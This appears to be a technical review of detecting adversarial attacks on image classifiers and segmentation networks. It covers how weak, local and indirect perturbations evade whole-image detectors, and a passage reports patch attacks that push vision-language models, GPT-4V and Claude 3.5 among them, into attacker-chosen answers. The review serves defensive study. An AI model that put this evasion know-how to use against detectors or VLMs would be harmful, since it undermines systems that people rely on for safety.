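An attack only has to push the network's output past a decision boundary, so if ε = 1 is enough, the attacker doesn't need a stronger perturbation. As Goodfellow and colleagues argue, the effect on a unit in the network grows in proportion to ε, whereas noise energy grows with ε². Halving ε therefore halves the effect on the network but leaves a detector only a quarter of the noise energy to find.

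An energy score cannot distinguish an attack from random noise with the same energy, even though the noise may have almost no effect on the network. The score can therefore catch the attack only if it would also flag the harmless noise.

*Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (Lorenz, Harder and colleagues, 2021) reports damage and detection at several attack strengths. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks, including two variants of PGD, that tries the next attack whenever one fails. The table shows the ImageNet results. ε is the largest change allowed, and the false alarm rates are again calculated from the F1 scores, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

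| ε | Attack succeeds | Image only: detection rate | Image only: false alarms | Internal features: detection rate | Internal features: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 99% | 29% | 99% | 5% |
| 4 | 100% | 91% | 45% | 97% | 10% |
| 2 | 100% | 72% | 67% | 83% | 19% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 56% | 55% | 69% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 96.9% | 58% | 55% | 59% | 41% |

The detector that uses only the image is close to chance at ε = 2, and at ε = 1 it flags clean and attacked images about equally often, even though the attack still succeeds on almost every image. Lorenz and colleagues report 99.3% accuracy for this detector at ε = 8, but that figure covers only the attacked images, and the detector also flags more than a quarter of the clean ones.

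The detector that uses internal features does considerably better. At ε = 4 it catches 97% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of clean images, so attacks of this strength can be detected. Its advantage shrinks at ε = 1, where it catches 69% of attacks and wrongly flags 35% of clean images.

On the 32-by-32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, the perturbation size needed to fool the classifier is closer to the size that detectors can pick up. AutoAttack succeeded on only 50% of images at ε = 1 and on 12% at ε = 0.5. Lorenz and colleagues leave open why such small changes are so effective on ImageNet. One possible reason is that ImageNet's larger images let the attacker combine more small changes. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, whereas CIFAR-10 has ten, so a small change may be enough to move an image into a neighbouring class.

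These attacks have a practical lower limit on the size of their changes. Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so saving an image rounds away any change smaller than 0.5.

Some attacks set no fixed limit on the size of the change and search for the smallest one that works. DeepFool, for example, repeatedly estimates where the nearest decision boundary lies and takes the shortest step towards it. Carlini and Wagner's attack balances the size of the change against its effect on the classifier's output. In the 2022 study by Lorenz and colleagues, both attacks succeeded on every image, and the random forest detector missed about half of the attacked 32-by-32-pixel ImageNet photographs. It also flagged about half of the clean ones, so it did no better than chance, even with internal features.

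### Can training on weak attacks help?

An energy score ignores the pattern of the perturbation, which may contain much more information than its strength. Suppose that a detector knew the attacker's pattern in advance, with $p_i = 1$ where the attack raises a value and $p_i = -1$ where it lowers one. It could compute

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, x'_i$$

A perturbation of strength ε raises this score by ε, so halving the strength halves the separation instead of quartering it. The pattern also has little in common with most ordinary scenes, so the scores of clean images would vary less. In reality, the pattern differs from image to image, so a detector can use only what the patterns share.

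Metzen and colleagues found evidence of such regularities. Their small detection network takes a classifier's internal features as input. On CIFAR-10, it was more than 90% accurate for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 10%, even though the FGSM and BIM attacks changed no pixel value by more than 4. They suggest that adversarial changes move an image away from typical images and toward a nearby class boundary. A detector could pick up this movement without measuring the amount of noise.

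Detectors trained on weak attacks also worked on stronger versions of the same attack, but detectors trained on strong attacks worked poorly on weak ones. A detector can separate strong attacks from clean images by a crude sign such as the amount of noise, and that sign is missing when the attack is weak. Training on weak attacks presumably forces the detector to use subtler signs, which are still present in stronger attacks.

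Detectors trained on BIM also detected FGSM on CIFAR-10, but detectors trained on FGSM did not reliably detect BIM. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the difference was small. A detector trained on FGSM was 84% accurate on BIM, and one trained on BIM was 88% accurate on FGSM.

In an experiment on this subset, Metzen and colleagues found that a detector trained directly on a weak attack can fail to detect it even when the images contain detectable evidence. They used an iterative attack that limited the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. At a limit of 400, a detector trained on the attack did no better than chance. For VGG16's usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, this limit corresponds to a root-mean-square change of only about 1. But a detector trained at a limit of 1,200, or a root-mean-square change of about 3, was 78% accurate on the weaker attack.

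This is one of the clearest cases of a detector catching a very weak iterative attack. But an accuracy of 78% could mean that it detects only 61% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. The same detector design also had some success with DeepFool, reaching 85% and 91% accuracy when trained and tested on the attack's two variants. However, Metzen and colleagues limited DeepFool's largest change to 6. The Fourier detector's failure therefore does not apply to every design.

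### When the network is confidently wrong

A detector can also examine the network's output, where even a weak attack may cause large changes. Maag and Fischer measured how uncertain a segmentation network is about each pixel. Their main measure is the entropy

$$E = -\sum_{y} p_y \log p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to class $y$. A pixel that the network labels "road" with 99% probability and "pavement" with 1% has an entropy of 0.06. If the two classes are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69.

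They averaged the entropy, two similar measures and the probability of each class over the image. Their simplest detector applies a threshold to the average entropy. Two others learn the normal range of all these averages from clean images and flag outliers. A fourth is a logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, which they trained on clean images and on images from one iterative attack with ε = 2. They chose a weak attack hoping it would help the detector with subtle cases. The method leaves the segmentation network unchanged and adds little computation.

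The detectors did worse against weaker FGSM attacks, as expected, since these change fewer labels. More surprisingly, they also did poorly against the untargeted iterative attack, despite the severe damage shown above. Under this attack, the network often assigned a few classes to large connected regions with high confidence, and entropy stayed high only along the borders. This lowered the average entropy, so a detector that flags only high entropy would miss the attack. The outlier detectors can also flag unusually low values, but they struggled too, which suggests that the averages often stayed within the range of ordinary images.

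This failure has a different cause from the one in the energy example. The attack leaves obvious errors in the segmentation map, but the average uncertainty does not reflect them. Attacks that pushed every pixel towards its least likely class were easier to detect, because they broke the map into many small regions with high uncertainty.

*Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024) extended the tests to five networks and more attacks on Cityscapes. Detection accuracy averaged 89.36% across attacks and networks. This figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses the threshold that gave the best accuracy in each case, whereas a real detector has to fix its threshold in advance. The untargeted iterative attack remained difficult to detect.

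Attacks that delete one class, such as pedestrians, were easier to detect than one might expect. For one network, DeepLabv3+, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 1.00, although most of the segmentation map stayed the same. A strong perturbation can still produce a small change in the output. In the 2023 experiments, one of these attacks could change each pixel value by about 25.

Maag and colleagues also found that attacks often did less damage to the two transformer networks, which combine information from across the whole image, than to the three convolutional networks, but attacks on the transformers were harder to detect. Missing an attack is less worrying if it does little damage, so a low detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much damage the missed attacks did.

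### Comparing an image with many phrases

A newer approach takes many measurements from one image. Vision-language models such as CLIP measure how well an image matches a piece of text by converting both into lists of numbers. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, use such a model to compare an image with a fixed set of general phrases in seven categories. They condense the results into 43 numbers, which a small network uses to decide whether the image is adversarial.

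Some of these numbers describe how the matches are spread over the categories and whether related phrases match the image about equally well. Others measure how far the matches are from those of clean images, and how much they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred or its contrast is adjusted. An attack that makes one wrong label look plausible may still disturb the wider pattern of matches.

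When Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained and tested the detector on the same attack, its AUROC ranged from 0.91 to more than 0.99 across three datasets and three versions of the model. When they trained it only on PGD and tested it on other attacks, the AUROC was still at least 0.90. It fell to an average of 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10 when the attacks also targeted the detector.

A much simpler detector, which uses only the probability of the most likely class, was far worse in some tests but slightly better in others. For PGD on one version of the model, its AUROC was 0.67 on the STL-10 dataset, compared with 0.98 for the new detector. On Tiny-ImageNet, the simpler detector scored 0.99 and the new one 0.98.

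These results provide little evidence about weak attacks because the limit for PGD was about 8 on STL-10 and about 10 on the other two datasets, at least twice the strength of the weak attacks that Klingner and colleagues' detector missed. With only the category measurements, the detector had an AUROC of 0.95 for PGD on CIFAR-10 but caught only 74% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. The full detector takes about 29 milliseconds per image on a fast graphics processor because it runs the model four times, while the simpler one takes about 6.

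### Testing several images together

If differences between scenes hide a weak attack, averaging over several images can bring it out. For $m$ independent images, the standard deviation of the average clean score is $\tau/\sqrt{m}$, so the separation becomes

$$d_m = \sqrt{m}\,\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\tau}$$

In the energy example with ε = 4, testing ten attacked images together raises the separation from 0.8 to 2.5 and the detection rate from 20% to 81%.

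Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, developed a test of this kind that uses a classifier's internal features instead of noise energy. It compares a batch of new images with a reference set of clean ones on two measures: how widely the features are spread within each set, and how much each image's features change when the test adds random noise to the image. Attacked images may react more strongly to the noise because they often lie near a decision boundary.

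The test then mixes the images from both sets, divides them at random many times, and computes the combined measure for each division. If the measure is larger for the original two sets than for 95% of the random divisions, the test raises an alarm. This limits the false alarm rate to 5% per batch without assuming any particular distribution of scores, provided that the clean images in the batch resemble the reference set.

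On CIFAR-10, the test flagged essentially every batch of ten images attacked by PGD at a limit of 4, while an earlier batch test flagged only 29%. This is the strongest result against weak iterative attacks among the methods described here, but the detection rate is for whole batches, not single images. The developers suggest that a second detector could then search a flagged batch for the attacked images.

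Clean images in a batch make an attack harder to detect. With 50 images per batch, the test flagged 90% of batches when 40% of the images were attacked, but only 35% when 20% were. The spread measure alone flagged 78% of batches at the 20% level, so combining the two measures does not always help.

A driving system would probably gain less from averaging scores over a batch. At 20 frames a second, ten consecutive frames cover half a second and show almost the same scene. The scene affects all ten scores in much the same way, so averaging them removes little of the variation between scenes. A batch drawn from many cars would be more varied, but an attack on one car would affect only a small part of it.

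Batch tests also respond to image changes that no attacker caused. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes can trigger an alarm if they affect the same features, and that the reference images must represent the system's operating conditions. A car that drives from sunshine into heavy rain might therefore need a different reference set.

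## What happens to a whole-image score when only part of the image is perturbed?

When a detector averages its measurements over an image, a very unusual value in one place may barely change the result. The clean parts of the image can hide a local perturbation, much as clean images in a batch can hide attacked ones. This effect is called dilution, and a simple model shows how large it can be.

### How averaging dilutes a local change

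Suppose a detector divides an image into $m = 32$ windows and gives each one a score $s_j$, where high scores are suspicious. On clean images, the scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The detector combines them into a standardised mean, which also has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j$$

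If an attack raises the scores of $k$ windows by $\delta$ each, the standardised mean rises by

$$\Delta Z = \frac{k\,\delta}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Suppose the attack raises one window's score by 4. That window would stand out on its own, since only about one clean window in 30,000 scores above 4. But $Z$ rises by only $4/\sqrt{32} = 0.71$. The threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is 1.645, so the detector catches $\Phi(0.71 - 1.645)$, or 17%, of these attacks. A detector that used the highest of the 32 scores would avoid this dilution, but any one of the windows could then cause a false alarm.

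The table shows what happens when the attack raises more windows by 4. The AUROC in this model is $\Phi(\Delta Z/\sqrt{2})$.

| Windows attacked | Rise in $Z$ | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 17% | 5% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 41% | 18% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 88% | 69% | 0.98 |
| 8 | 5.66 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.00 |

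In real images, the windows are not independent. A tree-lined street raises the noise score of many windows at once. If every pair of windows has a correlation of $\rho$, the rise becomes

$$\Delta Z = \frac{k\,\delta}{\sqrt{m\,(1 + (m-1)\rho)}}$$

When the window scores have a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$, raising one window's score by 4 raises $Z$ by 0.35, and the detection rate is 10%, compared with 17% for independent windows. Higher image resolution would not help much. With four times as many windows and a perturbation that still covers one thirty-second of the image, the detection rate would be 41% for independent windows but would stay at 10% with this correlation.

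A strong enough local change can be detected despite dilution. With 32 independent windows, the detector catches 95% of attacks that raise one window by about 19. Faint noise is unlikely to raise a window that much, but an adversarial patch might. In the earlier noise-energy example, the score's standard deviation across clean scenes was 20. Noise of ±4 on 1% of the values adds only 0.16 to the score, while a patch that shifts 1% of the values by 100 adds 100, or five standard deviations.

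Some scores limit how much one region can contribute. Klingner and colleagues' detector averages SSIM, which lies between −1 and 1. On clean KITTI images, the average for segmentation and depth edges is 0.44. If a patch destroyed all agreement in one thirty-second of the image, the average would fall only to about 0.43, however strong the patch was. This supports their expectation that local perturbations could escape detection, as long as the damage stays near the patch, but in many networks it spreads much further.

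### Changing one region to mislabel another

In the indirect local attacks of Nakka and Salzmann, the mask $M$ of pixels that the attacker may change does not overlap with a second mask, $F$, which marks the pixels whose labels the attacker wants to change. The attacker looks for the perturbation

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \sum_{j:\,F_j=1} J\big(t_j,\, f(x + M\odot\delta)_j\big) + \sum_{j:\,F_j=0} J\big(y_j,\, f(x + M\odot\delta)_j\big)$$

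where $f(\cdot)_j$ is the network's output at pixel $j$, $t_j$ is the label that the attacker wants there, and $y_j$ is the label that the network gave on the clean image. Minimising the first sum changes the target labels, and minimising the second keeps all the others as they were.

Nakka and Salzmann mainly targeted people and vehicles in Cityscapes images. They gave each target pixel the label of the nearest background, so a car might become road. More than 98% of the labels elsewhere stayed the same. The attacked segmentation map therefore looks like an ordinary street with less traffic, which is harder to recognise as wrong than a map full of random labels.

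The five networks compared differ in how much of the surrounding image they use to label each pixel. FCN relies mostly on nearby pixels. DRN covers a wider area with filters that skip over pixels. PSPNet adds averages over larger regions, while PSANet and DANet use information from all other positions at each position. Wider context usually makes segmentation more accurate, but it also lets a perturbation affect labels far away.

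In images of 512 by 1,024 pixels, Nakka and Salzmann allowed changes only in background areas at least a certain distance from any person or vehicle. The table shows the share of target pixels that received the attacker's label.

| Minimum distance | FCN | DRN | DANet | PSPNet | PSANet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 64% | 86% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50 pixels | 2% | 22% | 81% | 73% | 71% |
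| 100 pixels | 0% | 3% | 43% | 60% | 65% |
| 150 pixels | 0% | 1% | 10% | 23% | 47% |

A larger minimum distance also leaves the attacker fewer pixels to change, so distance alone may not explain the decline. The perturbations at 50 pixels or more were also strong, with the largest change averaging between about 64 and 120 on the 0–255 scale, depending on the network and distance. When the attacker could use the entire background, even with changes limited to about 2.5, the attack relabelled 79% to 85% of the target pixels in DANet, PSPNet and PSANet, but only 29% in FCN.

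In another version of the attack, Nakka and Salzmann also searched for the best places to perturb. They divided the background into rectangles of 60 by 120 pixels and added a penalty that pushed the changes to zero in as many rectangles as possible. They kept the rectangles with the largest changes and optimised the noise there again. With 95% of the background untouched, the attack still relabelled 44% of the target pixels in PSANet and 21% in both PSPNet and DANet, but only 1% in FCN. They call these attacks "adaptive" because the location depends on the image, not because the attacker knows about a detector.

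They also trained a single patch, placed at the centre of any image, to change as many labels as possible anywhere in the image, including under the patch itself. The patch could change pixel values by up to about 77. When it covered 2.3% of the image, it changed 60% of PSANet's labels, 11% of PSPNet's and 4% of FCN's. But PSANet's result depends heavily on the dataset. On the everyday photographs of VOC, a patch of the same relative size changed only 8% of its labels.

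### Three whole-image detectors compared

Nakka and Salzmann tested three whole-image detectors on these attacks. The spatial consistency check compares the network's labels on overlapping crops of the image. The resynthesis method uses a second network to redraw the photograph from the segmentation map and measures how much the result differs from the original. Their own detector adds up a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how unusual the network's internal features are.

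They used four kinds of attack. The strengths below are on the 0–255 scale, and the ranges cover four networks. The root-mean-square change is calculated over the whole image.

| Attack | Area open to change | Largest change | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 100% | 13–26 | 1.7–3.6 |
| Central patch | 2.3% | 77 | 7.6–7.8 |
| All background | about 86% | 5–18 | 0.2–0.5 |
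| Selected rectangles | about 13% | 26–36 | 0.6–1.2 |

The attack on all the background is local only in that it leaves people and vehicles untouched. When it succeeded on nearly every target pixel, it mislabelled about 14% of the image, so the targets covered about that much and the attacker could change the other 86%. The area given for the selected rectangles assumes that the attack used 15% of the background, as in the closest matching results in the appendix.

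The next table shows the image-level AUROC on Cityscapes. "Mislabelled" is the share of all pixels whose label changed.

| Network and attack | Mislabelled | Spatial consistency | Resynthesis | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, whole image | 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| FCN, central patch | 4% | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| FCN, all background | 13% | 0.57 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| FCN, selected rectangles | 1.7% | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
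| PSPNet, whole image | 83% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| PSPNet, central patch | 11% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| PSPNet, all background | 14% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| PSPNet, selected rectangles | 11% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| PSANet, whole image | 92% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PSANet, central patch | 60% | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PSANet, all background | 12% | 0.61 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| PSANet, selected rectangles | 10% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
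| DANet, whole image | 82% | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DANet, central patch | 10% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| DANet, all background | 13% | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| DANet, selected rectangles | 43% | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

Two entries look like mistakes. The attack on selected rectangles targets only people and vehicles, so it could hardly have mislabelled 43% of the image in DANet, and the appendix gives 9% for a very similar attack. The last two PSPNet rows also have identical AUROC values for all three detectors, but the appendix has different values for the most similar attacks. Neither problem affects the overall pattern.

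The spatial consistency check has an AUROC of 0.89 to 1.00 when the attack covers the whole image, but only 0.50 to 0.71 when it covers part of the image. In the 32-window model, an AUROC of 0.71 corresponds to detecting about 19% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. Resynthesis also does much worse on attacks that cover part of the image, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.82, except on the patch that changed 60% of PSANet's labels, where its AUROC is 1.00.

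The two detectors fail mainly because few labels change, even when the attacker can alter most of the image. Nakka and Salzmann suggest that the measurements stay close to those of a clean image when few labels change. Their PSPNet results for patches of different sizes fit this explanation.

| Patch area | Mislabelled | Spatial consistency | Resynthesis | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 0.57 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
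| 2.3% | 10% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 4% | 27% | 0.65 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 9% | 84% | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Resynthesis improves steadily as the mislabelled area grows, as the dilution model would predict. The spatial consistency check also depends on the attack's strength. When Nakka and Salzmann raised the largest change in PSPNet's background from about 13 to 51, the share of mislabelled pixels stayed at 14%, but the check's AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.88. The AUROC of resynthesis barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78, presumably because the segmentation map was almost the same.

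Whether averaging hides a local attack depends on what the detector measures. A detector based on noise energy would probably rank these four attacks differently, because the central patch has the largest root-mean-square change and so adds the most energy. With a standard deviation of 20 between clean scenes and a 5% false alarm rate, such a detector would catch about 90% of the central patches but only about 6% of the attacks on selected rectangles.

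### How the Mahalanobis score can survive summing

Nakka and Salzmann's detector also adds up its scores over the image, yet its AUROC in the main comparison never falls below 0.87. The score for the features $x_j^\ell$ at location $j$ of layer $\ell$ depends on how far they are from the average $\mu_c^\ell$ of each class $c$ in the training images:

$$C(x_j^\ell) = \max_c \Big[-\big(x_j^\ell - \mu_c^\ell\big)^{\!\top} \big(\Sigma^\ell\big)^{-1} \big(x_j^\ell - \mu_c^\ell\big)\Big]$$

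The covariance matrix $\Sigma^\ell$ describes how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to features that vary a lot. For example, suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and each is 5 away from the class average. The first lowers the score by 0.25 and the second by 25. A location that matches one of the class averages scores 0.

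Unlike SSIM, this score has no lower limit, and it falls with the square of each location's distance from its class average. A location ten times as far away counts a hundred times as much, so a few very unusual locations can noticeably change the sum.

An indirect attack also has to pass through the network's features to reach the labels it changes. In a network with wide context, this may disturb features in many places, which corresponds to a larger $k$ in the window model. Nakka and Salzmann identified the nearest class average at each location. The nearest classes mostly matched the predicted labels on clean images, but those in PSPNet's context layer were completely wrong on attacked images.

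Their results for smaller attack areas support this explanation. As they reduced the altered share of the background from 25% to 5%, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.73 on FCN, which uses little context, but stayed at 0.98 or above on PSPNet. But the attack on FCN also became fainter, and at 5% it relabelled only about 1% of the target pixels, so missing it would matter little. The decline on DANet, from 0.99 to 0.85, is more worrying because the attack at 5% still relabelled 21% of the target pixels.

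Very faint noise across the background was harder to detect. On the weakest attacks, the AUROC was 0.58 for FCN and 0.64 for DANet, although these attacks caused the networks to mislabel only 1% to 2% of the image.

On PSPNet and PSANet, by contrast, the AUROC was 1.00 even when no pixel value changed by more than about 0.26 on the 0–255 scale. Rounding could erase changes this small, so the test would be worth repeating on saved images.

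The comparison with the other two detectors is also somewhat uneven because Nakka and Salzmann trained their classifier on both clean and attacked images. The classifier is a logistic regression that combines the sums from five to seven layers. Each of the other two detectors produces one score from a fixed comparison and needs no attacked images to set a threshold.

Nakka and Salzmann used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. They do not specify which attacks were in the training data, or whether they trained a separate classifier for each attack. They also do not report testing the classifier on a kind of attack it had not seen. Its AUROC could be considerably lower on such an attack, as Metzen and colleagues found for some of their trained detectors.

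The test sets may also have been small. The attacks on people and vehicles used 150 images, so a 20% share would be 30 clean images and their attacked versions. An AUROC of 0.90 measured on a set that size has a standard error of about 0.04. The gap between the Mahalanobis score and the spatial consistency check is much larger than this error, but the small differences between networks could be due to chance.

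These results show that averaging can hide a local attack, but a whole-image score can still reveal it if the attack strongly disturbs the measured features.

### Finding the altered pixels or the mislabelled ones

After an alarm, a driving system would benefit from knowing which part of the scene to distrust. In an indirect attack, the answer is ambiguous because the altered pixels and the mislabelled pixels are in different places. For example, if noise on the road makes a car disappear from the segmentation map, a detector that looks for noise should flag the road but not the car, whose pixels are unchanged.

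Finding the altered pixels would show where the attack came from and help someone remove a sticker or cover that part of the image. Nakka and Salzmann instead looked for the mislabelled pixels, where the network's output is dangerous. They skipped the summing step and trained a second logistic regression to decide, from the Mahalanobis scores at each location, whether the attack had changed the label there.

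The pixel-level AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.98:

| Attack | FCN | PSPNet | PSANet | DANet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Central patch | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| All background | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Selected rectangles | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

The two lowest values matter least, because those attacks mislabelled more than 80% of the image and a system should then treat the whole image as unreliable. The other values are higher, but even a high AUROC can allow many false alarms when only a few pixels are wrong. For the selected rectangles on FCN, the AUROC was 0.89 and the attack mislabelled 1.7% of the image. If the pixel scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the correct pixels would catch about 54% of the mislabelled ones. Correct pixels would still make up about five in six flagged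 pixels, because they are so much more common. Grouping neighbouring pixels might help, since mislabelled pixels tend to form connected areas such as a missing car.

### Local attacks on vision-language models

Local perturbations have since also worked against models that answer questions about images. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided each image into 49 equal squares and altered at most four of them, or about 8% of the image. In most experiments, they limited the largest change to 16. They tested four openly available models in detail on three image datasets, and four others more briefly, including the commercial models GPT-4V and Claude 3.5.

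The similarity score measures how closely each model's answer matched a text chosen by the attacker, with 1 being a perfect match. The four main models had average scores between 0.80 and 0.88 on attacked images, compared with 0.37 to 0.52 on clean ones. GPT-4V scored 0.76 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.77, though newer models have since replaced both. Blanking out squares without adding adversarial noise gave scores of only 0.46 to 0.48, so hiding part of the picture does not explain the effect.

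Ai and colleagues did not test any detectors, and they altered only digital images, not physical scenes. In the window model, four altered squares out of 49 would be hard to detect by averaging the window scores. If each square raised its window's score by one standard deviation, the standardised mean would rise by 0.57, and a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would catch about 14% of the attacked images.

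## How would a detector be applied patch by patch?

Klingner and colleagues make this suggestion in a single sentence and don't specify the patch size, how to set the thresholds, or how to turn the local results into a decision. The following procedure is therefore a reconstruction, in which windows are the regions the detector scores.

1. Run the network once on the full image to get the segmentation and depth maps.
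2. Extract the edges from the image and from both maps, as in the whole-image detector.
3. For each of the three pairs, compute SSIM around every pixel. This gives three maps of local agreement.
4. Average each of these maps over the pixels in each window.
5. Compare the three averages with thresholds learned from windows of clean images.
6. Mark the window as suspicious if at least two averages are below their thresholds.
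7. Output a map of the suspicious windows, and use a final rule to decide whether to raise an alarm for the image.

For a window $W$ containing $|W|$ pixels, the score of one pair of edge maps is

$$S_W = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} \mathrm{SSIM}_i$$

Most of this already exists in the whole-image detector, because SSIM is an average over small neighbourhoods. In the standard version, which *Exact Histogram Specification Optimized for Structural Similarity* (2009) describes, a neighbourhood of 11 by 11 pixels slides over both images and produces a map with one value per pixel. The neighbourhood size varies between programs. For example, *Image Thresholding* (2026) uses the default of 7 in a common Python library. If $m$ windows of equal size tile the image, the whole-image score is simply the mean of the window scores:

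$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{W} S_W$$

The new detector therefore measures the same thing as the old one and differs mainly in how it pools the results. The network's input for KITTI is 192 by 640 pixels, which divides into 32 windows of 48 by 80 pixels. An attack that destroys all agreement between segmentation and depth in one typical window barely changes the whole-image score, but it lowers that window's score from 0.44 to about 0. A score that low is suspicious only if clean windows rarely produce it.

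The vote also works inside a window. Suppose an attack deletes a car from the segmentation map. The car's outline is still in the photograph and the depth map, so the segmentation disagrees with both, and two of the three scores fall. If the attack also deletes the car from the depth map, the two maps agree again but neither matches the photograph, so two scores still fall. In both cases, one of the two is the score between photograph and segmentation, which is already low on clean images and has little room to fall.

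A program should compute SSIM before cutting the edge maps into windows, because cutting them first would cut off the neighbourhoods at every window border. It should also keep using the full-image average to normalise the inverse depth. A separate average for each window would make the depth edges of distant objects look much stronger, and SSIM is sensitive to such differences in contrast.

### Choosing the window size

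A small window contains fewer measurements, so chance affects its score more. Suppose the local SSIM values have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and a window holds $n$ roughly independent neighbourhoods. The window's score then has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If an attack lowers the local values by $\delta$ over an area of $a$ neighbourhoods, and the window lies inside that area or contains all of it, the separation is

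$$d = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma} & \text{if } n \le a \\[2ex] \dfrac{\delta\, a}{\sigma\sqrt{n}} & \text{if } n \ge a \end{cases}$$

Enlarging the window helps until it is as big as the attacked area. Beyond that, it takes in clean pixels and dilutes the attack. A KITTI image has room for about 1,000 separate neighbourhoods of 11 by 11 pixels, and a 48-by-80-pixel window for about 32. For an attack on an area of that size that lowers the local values by half a standard deviation, the separations are:

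| Window | Neighbourhoods | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 × 40 pixels | 8 | 1.4 |
| 48 × 80 pixels | 32 | 2.8 |
| 96 × 160 pixels | 128 | 1.4 |
| Full image | about 1,000 | 0.5 |

This calculation leaves out differences in content. A tree can lower the local values across an entire window, and averaging more pixels of the same tree doesn't remove this effect.

Detecting forged areas in photographs involves the same trade-off. Every camera sensor leaves a faint noise pattern in its images, and a pasted object disturbs it. *A novel framework for image forgery localization* (2013) describes sliding a window over the image and using how well the noise matches the camera's pattern to decide whether each position is forged. Finding small forgeries requires small windows, which make the decisions less reliable. According to *SPN-CNN* (2020), the literature often recommends about 64 by 64 pixels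 as a compromise. *Large-Scale and Fine-Grained Evaluation of Popular JPEG Forgery Localization Schemes* (2018) compares detectors that look for traces of repeated JPEG compression. Those with small windows became less reliable when the traces were faint. Large windows worked better, including in areas with little detail.

A KITTI image would divide into 30 windows of 64 by 64 pixels. This size is only a starting point, because sensor noise and edge agreement are very different signals.

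The defender doesn't know the size of the attack in advance, so they could use several window sizes at once. The three smaller sizes in the table give 128, 32 and 8 windows, or 168 in total. Each window adds another chance of a false alarm, so the thresholds have to be stricter.

### When an attack straddles a boundary

An attack may also fall across the boundary between windows. If it is the size of one window and centred on a corner of the grid, each of four windows contains only a quarter of it. Overlapping the windows reduces this problem. The table shows the worst case for 48-by-80-pixel windows on a KITTI image. The last column assumes that an attack filling a window would raise its suspicion score by 4 standard deviations, and that an attack covering part of a window would raise it proportionally less.

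| Step from one window to the next | Windows | Share of the attack in the best window | Rise in that window's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full window | 32 | 25% | 1.0 |
| Half a window | 105 | 56% | 2.3 |
| A quarter of a window | 377 | 77% | 3.1 |

The extra windows need little computation because the network still runs only once. A program can store running totals of the SSIM map and compute the sum over any rectangle from four of those totals. Neighbouring windows share most of their pixels, so two alarms from overlapping windows are weaker evidence than two from separate windows.

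### Thresholds for sky, road and trees

Scores probably vary far more among clean windows than among clean images. In clear sky, the segmentation and depth maps should both have almost no edges, so the constants in the SSIM formula dominate and the score is close to 1. A tree's crown fills the photograph with edges but is a single class in the segmentation, so the photograph and the segmentation match poorly. Even an empty road can score low, because the depth changes steadily from row to row while the class stays the same.

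If all windows share one threshold, the clean windows with the lowest scores determine where it is set. Suppose clean sky windows score about 0.95, but 5% of all clean windows, mostly of trees, score below 0.05. Limiting false alarms to 5% of clean windows then means setting the threshold at 0.05. An attack could add false edges to the sky and lower its score to 0.4 without raising an alarm, even if no clean sky window scored below 0.9.

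One remedy is a separate threshold for each position, since images from a fixed camera usually have sky at the top and road at the bottom. But each threshold would then be based on only 200 window scores, one from each of the 200 KITTI images, instead of all 6,400. Another option is to group windows by the number of edges in that part of the photograph. Grouping them by predicted class would be risky, because the attacker can change the prediction. A car that the network mislabels as road would then be tested against the threshold for road.

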